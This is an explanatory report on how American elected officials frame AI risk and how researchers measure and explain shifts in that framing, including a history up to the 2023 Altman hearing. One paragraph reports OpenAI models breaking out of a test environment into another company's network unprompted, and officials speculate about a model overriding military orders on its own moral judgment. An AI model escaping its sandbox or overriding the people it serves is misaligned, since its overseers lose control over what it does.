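# How elected officials talk about AI risk, and what changes their language

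## What does it mean for an official to frame AI as a risk?

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, opened a hearing on artificial intelligence (AI) in the fall of 2016 with a warning about ceding the lead to China and Russia, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026). In the decade since, elected officials have spoken of dangers as different as biased software, lost jobs, a race against a foreign rival, chatbots that harm children, higher power bills, and machines that slip out of human control. Scholars of politics and communication call each way of describing an issue a frame. The frame affects policy because a legislator who fears a Chinese lead will want different laws from one who fears human extinction, or one whose constituents are angry about their electricity bills.

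Researchers most often use the definition by communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", that is, easier to notice and remember. A speaker who frames an issue can do up to four things at once: define a problem, say what causes it, make a moral judgment and recommend a remedy. In Entman's example, American news reports during the cold war identified certain civil wars abroad as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned their atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side. Few texts do all four. A senator can define a problem in one sentence without ever recommending a remedy, and many sentences in any speech don't frame anything.

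To show how wording can affect choices, Entman cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described the options as lives saved (200 for certain, or a one-in-three chance of saving everyone), 72 percent chose the certain option. When they described the same options as deaths (400 for certain, or a two-in-three chance that all 600 die), only 22 percent did. But choosing a response to an imaginary disease differs from forming a view of AI, and Entman warned that a frame in a text may not influence its audience. An official's words are therefore good evidence of what the official chose to stress, but weaker evidence of what anyone took from them.

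A frame also depends on what speakers leave out. Entman pointed out that before the Gulf War of 1991, American leaders argued over whether to attack Iraq immediately or try sanctions first, and hardly anyone with influence proposed that Iraq and Kuwait negotiate. He added that a frame becomes more powerful once it becomes a stock phrase, because people who use other words start to sound odd. "AI race" may already be such a phrase. Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, complained to a House subcommittee in January 2026 that "we just keep saying it", and asked what strategies the country had.

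### Six frames for AI

There is no definitive list of frames. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, the political scientist Daniel Schiff (2024) used three (innovation, competition and ethics) to study tweets by members of Congress from 2017 to 2019, and he acknowledged that the choice was partly subjective. A 2017 Department of Homeland Security analysis lists seven, including "Threat to Humanity." Schiff's three suit the early years, but describing how officials talk in 2025 and 2026 requires at least three more.

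An official who uses the *innovation frame* describes AI mainly as a source of growth, jobs and productivity. If the official mentions a danger, it is that government will stifle AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote on X in September 2026 that "we need AI to flourish" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). An official who uses the *competition frame* describes AI mainly as a contest with China or another rival, in which the danger is falling behind. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, used the standard version in January 2026 when he said that the United States "is in an AI arms race with China".

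The *ethics frame* covers bias, privacy, fairness and rights. Early on, it mostly concerned software that treats people worse because of their race or sex. A more recent example concerns political candidates. In a joint letter to AI companies on May 13, 2026, Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and his co-signers asked how the firms correct "biased, inaccurate, or partisan-sourced information" about candidates (Office of Representative Lawler, 2026).

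Officials use the *everyday-harm frame* when they talk about AI harms that constituents already face, such as chatbots hurting children, lost jobs, deepfakes and higher power bills. Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and her colleagues used it in a June 4, 2026 letter to safety executives at OpenAI and Google DeepMind about reports "linking ChatGPT and Gemini to shootings and suicides" (Office of Representative Foushee, 2026).

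The last two frames concern larger-scale disasters and differ over whether people or AI cause them. In the *misuse frame*, people use AI for cyberattacks, weapons or other serious harm. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned on November 17, 2026 that AI can find software flaws and "help attackers exploit them faster than many organizations can respond", in a letter posted by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026). In the *loss-of-control frame*, the AI itself is the danger, and the harm can extend to human extinction. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, said on April 29, 2026 that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

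These categories overlap. Cantwell and Rounds also wrote about AI agents accessing customers' bank accounts, where the bank could not always tell whether the customer had sent the agent or it was a "rogue actor". That could be misuse or loss of control, depending on facts the banks did not have. Officials can also raise several kinds of risk in one discussion. At a roundtable on April 16, 2026, described in a news report on the website of the Office of Representative Min, one member worried about federal workers who give sensitive data to chatbots and another about AI-made pornography that uses a real person's likeness. A third, John McGuire of Virginia, feared a loss of control in which a model might block American forces from killing because it had reached its own moral conclusion.

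Sometimes an official treats warnings about AI as the problem. In October 2026, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, accused Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing" (Stan, 2026, *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei*). A count of speeches that mention extinction would include critics like Moreno as well as officials who believe the warnings.

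### Same diagnosis, different remedy

Officials can agree on some of Entman's four parts and disagree on others. The split that matters most for policy occurs when they share a diagnosis (the problem and its cause) but propose different remedies. The race with China is the clearest example. Guthrie, Representative Andy Barr of Kentucky, and Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, all agreed that the country must stay ahead. But Guthrie invoked the race to support a bill that would let the president waive environmental rules for mineral refineries, Barr wanted more coal power for data centers, and Meeks wanted to stop sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Joe Khawam, a former State Department attorney, told Roll Call that the competition is real but that the narrative is "used to unlock" policies that people should judge on their merits.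 He has a point, and it means that an official's diagnosis is a poor predictor of their vote.

Conversely, one fact can fit several frames. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) observe in *Method, Mind, and Morality* that an investor may see the algorithm behind a social media feed as an exciting feature, while a parent may see it as a threat to mental health. Politicians showed this more clearly in the spring of 2026. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. The company did not release it to the public but shared it with selected firms so they could repair their software, an effort it named Project Glasswing.

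Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, responded the same day by framing the risk as misuse. He said that hackers were already using AI and that he hoped industry would speed up its patching (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner Statement on Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, 2026). Five weeks later, 35 House members of both parties described much the same problem but wanted more from government. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Latta (2026), they asked the White House to coordinate the repair of AI-discovered flaws and set up a voluntary scheme for early access by vetted defenders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who is appointed rather than elected, welcomed the same model, saying it would keep America ahead of China (Miami Herald, *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*).

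Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, used three frames in one letter about Mythos, reproduced in his office's *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026). He wrote that America must be first to build AI that improves AI, and that bad actors could turn the technology on Americans. He also raised "unresolved questions" about whether people can keep powerful systems under control, especially as companies pursue superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

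Banks and Sanders sound alike on that last point, but they proposed very different remedies. Banks wanted the administration to consider mandatory reporting by AI companies, and he rejected arms-control agreements with China because he expected China to cheat. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed permanently banning superintelligence, pausing advanced AI until a regulator has written safety rules, and seeking international agreements against superintelligence everywhere, according to the Office of Senator Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

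Officials can frame an event as one kind of risk even when it seems to fit another. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into another company's network without being instructed to. Five Democratic senators discussed the incident in an August 3 letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026). They mentioned the risk of misaligned models but wrote mostly about competition, arguing that abrupt and secretive federal limits on American models would push customers toward Chinese ones. They noted that the company under attack had to use a Chinese model to investigate because the safeguards on American models interfered. They proposed a law with predictable rules. In a letter from the Office of Senator Sanders that same month, Sanders told the heads of three AI companies that "we have seen human loss of control" and proposed a pause.

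### Attention, frame, position and action

Accounts of Congress and AI often conflate four things that can change independently. Attention is how much officials talk about AI, and the frame is how they describe it. A position is a stance for or against a particular measure. Action is how officials use the powers of their office, such as by introducing a bill, scheduling a vote or casting one. Schiff measured attention and frame separately, first counting the tweets about AI and then sorting them by frame. Only 1,477 of about 1.1 million tweets concerned AI, so even a large shift in frames would have affected a small fraction of the total.

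The second week of September 2026 shows how much the four can differ. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months, posted that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Attention jumped, and within days dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Members also took new positions. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress, and Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wanted a select committee on AI. Action did not keep pace. The House had four days of work left before the election, Solender reported, and its leaders planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centers.

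Individual members also take positions that their language would not predict. One senior committee Democrat, who spoke on condition of anonymity, said of Coxon "I think he's wrong", but supported a select committee anyway, partly because it would spare the member's staff the work of learning about AI. Moran wrote in his post that he wanted AI "to flourish", but he had joined Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in introducing a bill to make developers build a human-operated "kill switch" into AI systems.

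Political scientists use the term position-taking for public statements that politicians make to please an audience, whether or not action follows. Such statements can be sincere, but announcing "forthcoming legislation", the phrase in the Sanders and Casar press release, commits a politician to less than introducing a bill does, and introducing a bill commits them to less than voting for it.

### Where the words come from

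The evidence for this comes from several kinds of record, each with its own author and audience. Aides usually write a floor speech, and the member delivers it to a sparsely attended chamber, a television feed and the official transcript. Nobody has to answer it. On February 25, 2026, Sanders followed a colleague's speech on immigration enforcement and spoke of "the most profound technological revolution in world history" (Congressional Record, 2026). In a hearing, staff typically prepare the questions, but a witness's answer can lead a member to depart from the script. The audience includes the witness, the other members and anyone who later sees the clip.

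Communications staff write press releases in the member's name for reporters and constituents. Many public letters reach the same readers, even when they are addressed to someone else. Banks addressed his letter to five senior officials, and his office then released it under a headline about "Strong AI Oversight". Much of the text is about the race with China, and most of the oversight consists of questions. Joint letters need even more caution, because few of the signers wrote them. The House letter on Mythos has 13 footnotes, two of which cite papers from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The letter is decent evidence of what 35 members would accept, but much weaker evidence of how any one of them talks.

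Posts on social media are shorter and more frequent, and members or their aides may write them. A member often has separate official, campaign and personal accounts, and Schiff used whichever had the most followers. Members post to inform, to claim credit and to look responsive. Earlier research he cites found that politicians prioritize much the same issues on Twitter as in press releases and in parliament. This supports using posts to measure which issues politicians pay attention to, but they may still frame an issue differently in each place.

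Interviews come closest to unprepared speech, but the reporter chooses both the question and the quotation. When asked about AI after the Mythos news, Cruz put "enormous productivity gains" first among the effects of its progress, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. Interviews can also be anonymous, as was the one that produced the remark about Coxon, which probably would not have appeared in a press release.

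### Why the words might change

Rivalry with China could change how officials frame AI, if they come to see every AI question as a question of who is ahead, or find it useful to present it that way. News of AI capabilities could also change the frame. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders announced his proposed ban on the day OpenAI released a powerful new model. Lobbying and campaign money may also have an influence. That suspicion is behind The Tech Oversight Project's *COALITION LETTER* (2026), in which 14 groups urged House Democrats to disavow the endorsement of Leading the Future, an AI super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). Elections give members another motive, since 70 percent of respondents in a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll expected AI to reduce job opportunities.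 Party alignment may determine the frame for members who follow their leaders' cues, such as the long-standing Republican principle, described in NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry as the Pentagon Cracks Down*, that regulation that slows AI is dangerous because of the race with China.

Most real cases fit more than one of these. Sanders made his announcement on the day of a model release, two months before the midterm elections, and more than four months after his "runaway train" remark, so the date alone cannot show why he made it.

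## How can a change in framing be measured and its cause tested?

Researchers have to show that officials changed how they talk about AI before they can explain why. To do this, they collect as many statements as they can, sort them into frames by a fixed rule, which they call coding, and compare each frame's share over time. Striking quotations aren't enough to show a change, because at least one of the 535 members of Congress is almost always saying something alarming. They can sort the statements using keyword lists, human readers or language models, each of which makes different kinds of errors.

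### Three ways of coding text

A keyword dictionary is a list of words that stand for a frame. For the competition frame, it might include "China", "race" and "falling behind". A computer then counts every statement that contains at least one of them. This takes little effort, and anyone who repeats the count will get the same answer. But the method doesn't distinguish between meanings of a word, so it would also count remarks about a Senate race, and remarks about bias based on race, which belong to the ethics frame.

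Precision and recall measure such errors. Precision is the share of flagged statements that use the frame, and recall is the share of statements using the frame that the method flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 statements describe a loss of control, and a dictionary flags 80 statements, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 60/80, or 75 percent, and its recall is 60/100, or 60 percent. Adding words to the dictionary usually raises recall and lowers precision.

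People are bad at writing keyword lists. King, Lam and Roberts, in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, asked 43 people, mostly political science undergraduates, for words that would pick out posts about Obamacare from 10,000 tweets about healthcare. Together they came up with 149 words, but 66 percent of the words came from only one person each, and no two people wrote the same list. In a similar exercise on the Boston Marathon bombing, the average mood of the selected tweets varied widely depending on whose list the researchers used.

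Political language also changes, often deliberately. Supporters of "gay marriage" began to say "marriage equality", so a search for only the old phrase would have missed many of them and found a larger share of their opponents. Such changes can make a frame's measured use change when its actual use hasn't. Suppose 20 percent of statements about AI use the loss-of-control frame in each of two years. If a dictionary catches half of the statements that use the frame in the first year and 80 percent in the second, because more speakers now use its words, the measured share rises from 10 to 16 percent.

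Keywords therefore work better as a wide first search. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) used them to find 19,411 candidate speeches in 33 parliaments, then used a language model to select the 5,317 about AI and work. Another option is active learning, in which a person labels some documents and the software chooses which ones the person should label next. *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (2022) found that active learning identified relevant documents relatively well across different settings if the person labeled enough documents.

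Human coders can follow an argument and notice sarcasm. They work from a codebook of written definitions and rules. At least two should read the same texts separately so that researchers can see how often they agree. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading when a frame is rare. If two coders each mark 5 percent of statements at random, they will agree about 90 percent of the time, nearly always because neither marked the statement.

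Researchers correct for chance agreement with measures such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean, all doctoral students, coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Their alpha ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to slightly below zero for emotive rhetoric. They agreed 90 percent of the time on whether texts raised commercial issues, but their alpha for that question was only 0.37.

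They had deliberately skipped training and discussion, so an experienced team would probably do better. Two coders of news frames in *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) started at a kappa of 0.57 and reached 0.84 after discussing their disagreements and recoding those articles. The higher figure partly reflects that discussion, so two new coders using the same codebook might score close to 0.57 again. Clearer rules are a more lasting fix. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one task, adding definitions and guidance on mixed cases, their alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. AI frames overlap, so a codebook for them needs similar definitions and guidance.

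Human coding is too slow for hundreds of thousands of press releases, so researchers increasingly give the codebook to a language model and check a sample of its answers. Nakamura and colleagues tested 13 models on their 14 tasks. On the seven tasks where the humans agreed most, the average alpha among humans was 0.61, and alpha between the humans and each model except the oldest was between 0.47 and 0.64. On these tasks, the models also matched the humans less often on texts that the humans disagreed about. They gave the same answer as one human about 89 percent of the time when the other two agreed, but only 66 percent of the time when the other two disagreed.

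*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons not to leave the coding of text to language models alone. The researchers used 18 models to label text for 37 tasks, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses of the kind social scientists study, such as whether one party's manifestos are further right than another's. Even with the best models, about 31 percent of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels. Frame classification was among the worst tasks, with error rates above 65 percent in some setups. By choosing among models and rewordings of the instructions, the researchers could reverse the direction of a real effect in 68 percent of cases.

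The two findings are compatible. A coder can be right nine times out of ten and still produce a false trend if the mistakes fall mostly on one party or one year. For example, a model might code a Democrat's remark about AI and jobs as a warning and a Republican's similar remark as a promise. Chueri and Törnberg guarded against this by not telling their model which party a speaker belonged to. The 31 percent figure is probably too high for current models, since Nakamura and colleagues tested some much newer ones. It also depends on taking human labels as the truth, which they dispute. But Baumann and colleagues found no relation between how well humans agreed on a task and how often model coding led to a wrong conclusion, so high agreement alone doesn't ensure that the conclusion is right.

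The choice of frames can also make measurement unreliable. *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025) reports a test of whether a model could detect any frame at all in passages from European Parliament debates about AI. The model flagged only passages that contained a frame (precision 1.00), but missed more than a fifth of such passages (recall 0.78). The list of frames included both "AI Risks" and "AI Concerns", which few readers could reliably tell apart. Before trusting a trend in how Congress frames AI, a reader should see the model's agreement with human coders for each frame, party and period, not just overall.

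### Did members change, or did the speakers?

A group's language can change because the same people speak differently, which this report calls conversion, or because different people speak or some speak more than before, which it calls a composition effect. Even perfect coding doesn't distinguish the two. *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identifying Partisan Framing of Climate Change* (Van Matre, Krakoff and Fullerton, 2025) found that Republicans in Congress increasingly used denialist language about climate in floor speeches between 1987 and 2017. Over thirty years a party replaces most of its members in Congress, so its language can change a great deal even if no individual's does.

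A piece of arithmetic separates the two. Let *s* be a member's share of all the group's statements about AI, and *f* the share of that member's statements that use a given frame. Multiplying *s* by *f* for each member and adding up the results gives the group's overall rate. Between two periods, that rate changes by

**sum of (average *s* × change in *f*) + sum of (average *f* × change in *s*)**

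where each average is taken over the two periods. The first sum is conversion and the second is the composition effect. Together they account for the whole change exactly.

Take two members, A and B:

| | Statements before | With the frame | Statements after | With the frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 80 | 8 (10%) | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| Member B | 20 | 12 (60%) | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| Total | 100 | 20 (20%) | 100 | 35 (35%) |

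The frame's share rises from 20 to 35 percent, but neither member's rate changed, so conversion is zero. A's share of the statements fell by 0.3, which contributes 0.10 × −0.3, or −3 points. B's share rose by 0.3, which contributes 0.60 × 0.3, or 18 points. The composition effect is therefore 15 points, the entire increase, so the rise doesn't show that Congress has become more aware of the danger.

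Now suppose A also changes and uses the frame in 20 percent of the later statements instead of 10. The total reaches 40 percent. Conversion accounts for 6.5 points of the 20-point rise (A's average share of 0.65 times a change of 0.10), and composition for the other 13.5.

*Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* explains that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa developed the method to measure how much of the difference between two populations' death rates came from their age structures. Researchers still use it that way. *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021* applies the same formula, with mothers' ages in place of members of Congress. Kitagawa's three-part version reports the interaction separately. In the second example, using starting values as weights would give 8 points for conversion, 15 for composition and −3 for the interaction, because the member who changed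 also spoke less. Averaging splits the −3 points equally between conversion and composition.

The answer also depends on the unit of analysis. If A and B belong to the same party, running the formula on parties instead of members shows only that the party's rate rose from 20 to 35 percent, so the whole increase looks like conversion. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) runs a similar calculation on politicians' tweets by party family, then repeats it by party to check for shifts hidden within the families. For AI in Congress, researchers have to run the calculation on individual members. Even then, a member who moves from floor speeches to posts on X may seem to convert when only the venue has changed.

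New speakers are hard to classify because they have no earlier *f*. One solution is to assume that they would have spoken the same way before, which assigns their effect to composition. This assumption matters for AI because most members had said little about it until recently. A composition effect is still a political change, as when worried members start talking and relaxed ones stop, but it isn't persuasion.

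### What each explanation predicts

Once researchers know whose language changed and when, they can compare the result with what each explanation would lead them to expect.

| Explanation | When language should shift | Whose | Towards which frame | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry with China | After a visible Chinese advance or a dispute over chips | Both parties, starting with members who work on defense and foreign affairs | Competition | Chinese advances produce no shift, or the shift comes first |
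| News of AI capabilities | Within days of a model release, an incident or an expert's warning | Both parties, starting with members who follow technology | Misuse or loss of control, depending on the news | The shift starts before the news, or equally dramatic news has no effect |
| Lobbying and campaign money | After meetings, donations or advertising, or before a key vote | Members whom the donors support or threaten | Innovation and competition if industry pays; risk frames if safety groups do | Recipients already talked that way, or similar members without the money change just as much |
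| Elections and public opinion | As polls move and election day approaches | Members in close races or with worried constituents | Everyday harm | Members in safe seats and those retiring shift just as much |
| Party alignment | After a president or party leader takes a side | The leader's own party, perhaps with the other moving the opposite way | Whichever frame the leader uses | Both parties move together, or members move before their leaders |

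A member who praises innovation after receiving industry money fits the third row, but donors also seek out politicians who already agree with them. The last column is therefore the most useful. If both parties make the same shift in the same week, party alignment probably isn't the main cause. A member who used the same words for two years before a donation is poor evidence that donations change what members say.

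### Testing for a cause

Researchers often use an event study to test the effect of news. They line up statements by the number of days before or after an event, use the earlier days to estimate what would have happened without it, and measure how far the later statements differ from that estimate. The event should come as a surprise, since members may react early to one they expect. Researchers should also try placebo dates, when nothing relevant happened. If a jump appears on those dates too, the method is picking up ordinary noise or an existing trend. With a long enough daily series, researchers can also test whose language tends to change first, as Schiff did with tweets by the public and by policymakers.

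But several possible causes can occur at the same time. On January 20, 2025, Donald Trump took office and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that alarmed much of Washington. A new Congress had convened less than three weeks earlier. Comparing speeches from before and after that month would show a change, but a researcher could attribute it to China, the new president or the new members, depending on which they had set out to study. Adding more speeches wouldn't separate the three causes, because they all arrived in the same month.

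Researchers can estimate an event's effect with a difference-in-differences design. They measure the change among members the event affected and subtract the change among similar members it didn't affect. Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 came eight weeks before the midterm elections, so both the news and the campaign could have changed how senators spoke, but only about a third of senators faced voters that year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the everyday-harm frame rose from 30 to 50 percent among senators on the ballot and from 30 to 42 percent among the rest. Researchers would attribute 8 points to the election, and the 12-point rise that both groups shared would need another explanation, such as the news.

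This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed equally without the election. Researchers can check whether they were changing in parallel before it, but not whether they would have continued to. The comparison is weaker for campaign money, because super PACs choose their targets and may choose members who were about to change anyway. A senator who isn't a target may also become more careful after watching a colleague lose to heavy advertising, and the comparison would then understate the money's effect. For news that reaches every member on the same day, there may be no unaffected group.

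### Whose words are in the record?

All these designs treat a statement as evidence about the member whose name is on it, even though aides write much of the text. The decomposition cannot distinguish a member who has changed their mind from one who has hired a press secretary with a different vocabulary. Researchers can compare prepared text with interviews and other unscripted remarks, and check whether a shift coincides with a change of staff.

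In hearings, the chair has the most influence over what members talk about, because chairs pick the topics and most of the witnesses. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines the transcripts of six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, under a Democratic majority. One hearing was about election deepfakes and another was about the future of journalism. Either topic could lead senators to mention everyday harms more often, even if none of them had changed their mind. The witnesses came largely from the technology industry, and Leach argues that senators adopted their views of AI, including the idea that its progress is inevitable.

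Some of her examples fit that claim better than others. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI might one day help cure cancer but couldn't yet. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among its "enormously productive uses" without Altman's caveat. But Leach also pairs an Nvidia executive's remark that the genie was out of the bottle with a similar one that Senator Cory Booker had made two hearings earlier, so Booker can't have borrowed it from that witness. The order of the remarks matters as much as their resemblance, and it is easier to study now that *C-QUERI* (2025) provides a dataset of individual questions and answers from congressional hearings. Researchers can also use the dataset to compare how the two parties question the same witness, which removes much of the chair's influence.

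A count of statements gives no weight to members who say nothing about AI, although their votes count as much as anyone's, and a database of members' views has little to record about them. Some don't care about AI, some haven't decided, and some don't want to annoy a donor or a president. Offices that make many statements get too much weight. Counting members as well as statements is a sensible check, because it keeps a hundred posts by one senator from being mistaken for a view shared by many members.

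The newest difficulty is that AI may have helped write officials' statements. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reported on a Penta Group survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff. Six in ten used AI at least daily, including 69 percent of Republicans and 57 percent of Democrats. Forty percent used it to write or edit statements, memos and reports. The sample included people in federal agencies and the administration, so the figures don't describe congressional offices alone.

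In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the Congressional Record since 2023 through AI-detection software. It classed about 3 percent of floor speeches as largely AI-written, compared with 26 percent of extensions of remarks, the written tributes and commentary that members add to the record. The AI-written texts were wordier and less specific. Within each party, they were also more socially progressive, by about 30 percent of the gap between the parties. Decker thinks this reflects the models' own style and the kinds of text that offices give them. If so, a drafting tool could raise the count of some frames even if no one in the office had changed their views. Decker first reported that aides carried their AI habits from office to office, but withdrew that result after finding an error.

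Other parliaments show a similar rise. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a detector on older texts and AI-written imitations of them. Between 2021 and early 2026, the share of whole documents it flagged rose from 0.1 to 2.1 percent for British written statements and from almost nothing to 6.5 percent for Swedish motions. None of the texts disclosed AI use. False alarms on whole documents were very rare, but the detector was less reliable on single paragraphs. The share of British paragraphs it flagged was already rising in 2022, although ChatGPT was not released until the end of that year.

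In the largest test for Congress, *the em—dash em—beds in Congress*, Czuma (2026) counted em-dashes in 146,239 press releases from 480 House and Senate offices between 2021 and 2025. He counted only dashes with no space on either side, a form that language models tend to use and that Associated Press style, common in American press writing, rules out. He registered his plan in advance and set the dividing line at ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022.

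The rate stayed between 0.10 and 0.12 dashes per 1,000 characters from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 0.22 in 2025. The share of releases with at least one such dash rose from about 13 percent in the early years to 25 percent. The rate did not increase at any of three placebo dates before ChatGPT. Among the 224 offices present in every year, it rose from 0.103 in 2024 to 0.192 in 2025, so newly arrived members can't explain most of the increase. In the decomposition's terms, the change is largely conversion of offices, though not necessarily of the members themselves.

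The result is less certain than those numbers make it appear. Czuma had required the rate after ChatGPT to be at least 1.5 times the earlier one. It was 1.55 times when he pooled all the text but only 1.43 times when he averaged the years. He had also promised to treat the test as confirmed only if the dashes that follow a city's name at the top of a release remained in no more than 2 percent of releases after he stripped them. They remained in 4 to 7 percent each year. These dashes probably didn't cause the rise, since most have spaces around them and they were most common in 2021, but by his own rule the finding is exploratory.

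The bigger problem is that about 97 percent of the increase came in 2025, when better models, a new Congress and a new administration all arrived. There was no jump when ChatGPT came out. The rise was about the same in both parties, which is evidence against attributing it simply to the incoming majority. Even so, Czuma can't tell whether existing staff took up new tools or new staff brought new habits. He also didn't measure frames, and an office's use of dashes doesn't show what it thinks about China. But if the way offices write can change this much in a year, a new phrase that spreads only through press releases is weak evidence that members have changed their minds. It is stronger evidence when members also use the phrase in answers to reporters or in follow-up questions to a witness, where they have less time to consult a chatbot.

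## How did American officials speak of AI risk from 2016 to 2024?

On November 30, 2016, Senator Ted Cruz chaired "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence", which he called the first congressional hearing on the subject. He mostly used the innovation frame. His remarks, which his office published in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, begin with the Industrial Revolution and Henry Ford's assembly line, then cover self-driving cars, earlier diagnosis of disease and a forecast that AI could double annual economic growth rates by 2035. He devoted one sentence to privacy. He turned to the competition frame only near the end, when he said that "ceding leadership in developing artificial intelligence to China, Russia and other foreign governments" could affect national security.

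Loss of control also came up at the hearing. According to CRA's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016), an account by an association of computing researchers, Cruz mentioned SkyNet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He also asked whether Elon Musk was right to worry that AI might mean "summoning the demon". The witnesses, who included OpenAI's cofounder Greg Brockman, saw no imminent threat. Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University called the systems of the day "idiot savants" and said that what kept him up at night was the shortage of trained workers. But the witnesses all agreed it was time to start thinking about the dangers. So senators had the idea of rogue AI six years before ChatGPT, but they had little reason to take it seriously.

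Congress then paid AI much more attention. The *2021 AI Index Report*, published at Stanford University (Zhang, Mishra, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2021), found more than three times as many mentions of AI in the 2019–2020 Congress as in the previous one. Bloomberg Government, which supplied the data, counted documents that contained an AI keyword, not speeches. It found 486: 173 pieces of legislation, 70 committee reports and 243 reports by the Congressional Research Service, whose analysts work for members. Half of the documents came from analysts rather than politicians, and a long bill with one clause on AI counted as much as a bill entirely about AI.

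A second count, by McKinsey, covered the proceedings of Congress, so it came closer to measuring what members said aloud. It also rose in 2020. But McKinsey searched only for the full phrases "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", so it missed members who said only "AI". Neither count shows how members described the risks.

For his dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), Schiff studied federal policy documents and policymakers' statements in traditional and social media, including during the period covered by his later study of tweets by members of Congress. He found that officials gave ethics a good deal of attention, but that their treatment of it was partly superficial and they tended to fold it into their concern with economic innovation and geopolitical competition. The subtitle of the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), "With Great Power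 Comes Great Responsibility", could apply to any of these three subjects.

### The Altman hearing

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 the following March. The release of GPT-4 prompted an open letter asking AI developers to pause work on more powerful systems for six months (Fortune, 2023). On May 16, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Richard Blumenthal chaired. Josh Hawley of Missouri, its senior Republican, said the subcommittee couldn't have held the hearing a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". His remark is decent evidence that news of AI capabilities increased attention, because he was explaining why he was there.

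Blumenthal began by playing a recording that sounded like his own voice. Software trained on his floor speeches produced the audio, and ChatGPT wrote the script, which was about personal data, disinformation and biased algorithms. The script used the ethics frame, which suited his record on consumer protection and civil rights. In his own remarks, Blumenthal listed some of the same harms but said that "perhaps the biggest nightmare" was the loss of huge numbers of jobs.

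Blumenthal returned to jobs when he questioned Altman, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Altman had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal read him the line and added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman went along with this and talked about employment. Another witness, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, then pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear and that it probably wasn't unemployment. Altman replied that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", but he did not mention deaths, and nobody at the hearing used the word "extinction".

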